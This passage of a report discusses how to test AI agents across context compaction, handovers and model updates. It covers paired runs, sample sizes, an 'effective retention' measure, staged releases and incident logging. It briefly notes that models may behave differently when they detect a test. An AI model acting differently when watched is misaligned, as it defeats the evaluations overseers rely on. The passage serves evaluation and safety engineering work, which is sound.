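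A test of compaction would compare three copies of a model, one that keeps its full history, one that continues from a summary, and one that gets the summary with the user's instructions restated. A test of a handover would compare a copy that continues undisturbed with one that passes its work to a fresh copy of the same model and one that passes it to a different model. This would separate the effect of the handover from that of the second model's ability. For a model update, the old and new versions could each finish the same half-done jobs, since a test that starts every job from the beginning would miss problems with resuming unfinished work.

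Large effects take few tests to detect. If compaction makes an agent break a rule in 30 per cent of runs, as in Chen's experiments, ten independent pairs have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one violation. An effect of 1 per cent needs about 300 pairs for a similar chance.

Test transitions have to resemble real ones. Wang and colleagues found that far more constraints survived compaction when the history was short. In the tool-use setting, up to about 90 per cent survived at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the history grew towards 100,000. A company that forced compaction early to save money, and so tested only short histories, could wrongly conclude that it had no problem.

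Tests also have to use the same models as the product. Salle and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summaries for three larger ones. At reproducing research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with Haiku's summaries as with its own, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Switching to a cheaper summariser therefore creates a new combination of models that needs its own test.

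Task scores aren't enough to test a transition, because an agent can lose rules in compaction without scoring any worse. The tester should give the agent a few side constraints, create an opportunity to break each one after the transition, and check the record of its actions. The best constraints are ones the agent would often break if it hadn't been told about them.

To allow for rules that an agent would follow anyway, Wang and colleagues use a measure they call effective retention:

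(compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) ÷ (compliance with the constraint restated − compliance without it)

A score of 1 means that compaction did no damage, and 0 means that the constraint had no effect after compaction. In the experiment with free responses, effective retention was only about 6 per cent. Testers should also check whether the summary contains the constraint, because an agent can obey a constraint by luck after losing it, or break one that it still has.

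Paired runs don't give a failure rate for real use unless the tester also knows how often the transition occurs. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so the runs should start from points in real sessions whose users have agreed to this use.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose again that a fault affects one task in 100,000, in a service that handles a million tasks a day. The first failure appears after an average of 100,000 tasks, whether the company releases the new version to everyone or to 1 per cent of users. The staged release limits the damage after that. If the company takes a day to notice the failure and withdraw the version, a full release would cause about ten more failures in that time, while a release to 1 per cent of users would probably cause none.

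The first stage therefore has to last long enough for the fault to appear. With 1 per cent of users, that would take ten days on average, so a one-day trial would probably miss it. The number of failure-free tasks so far can help decide how large the next stage should be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on this for automated vehicles, in which each stage depends on a cautious estimate of the chance of getting through the next period without a failure.

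Big steps are risky even after a long run without failures. Suppose a company initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely for a new version. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the chance of completing the next 1,000 without one is 91 per cent, but the chance for the next 10,000 is only 50 per cent. Good evidence from earlier tests would justify larger steps.

Evidence collected before a system changes may not apply afterward. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that estimates of vehicle safety often assume a constant failure rate, which may not hold after a software update or a change in the environment. A company that updates its model halfway through a staged release should start collecting evidence again from zero, or have good reasons to think the update didn't make anything worse.

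Staged releases can also miss faults that appear only at scale. A few Waymo cars requesting help at dark traffic lights would not have created a queue. A slow release also keeps two versions running side by side for longer, so any incompatibility between them has more time to cause a failure. For a change to how machines exchange data, it may be safer to test the mixture of versions thoroughly first and then switch over quickly.

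### What incident reports need to record

Real use will always include far more transitions than any test, so analysts could eventually use good incident reports to answer questions that would require too much testing. To calculate a rate ratio from these reports, an analyst would need the following information.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The mode before the trouble began | The failure itself can change the mode |
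| The last transition, and the time and number of steps since | Analysts can compare different definitions of when a transition ends |
| When the error occurred and when somebody noticed it | A lost instruction may do no harm for hours |
| The versions of the model, the summariser and the surrounding software | An update can change the failure rate |
| The user's instructions, and the summary if there was one | These show whether the agent had lost a rule or ignored it |
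| Exposure: the number of transitions and steps in all sessions, including those without incidents | Without it, there is no rate |

The company that runs the service has to supply the exposure, since the person who reports an incident can't. The exposure should be fairly easy to collect, because the software that triggers a compaction or changes the model can also count how often it does so. These counts would reveal much less about users than the conversations would.

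Detail missing from the records can be hard to make up for later. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor in an automated car that can fail by missing a danger or by braking needlessly. A log might show four failures in 50,000 decisions without showing which kind they were. Salako and Muhammad show that even if an analyst makes cautious assumptions to allow for this, using such records can overstate the software's safety to a dangerous degree. They suggest that logs should ideally record the software version, the inputs and the mode for every decision, including successful ones.
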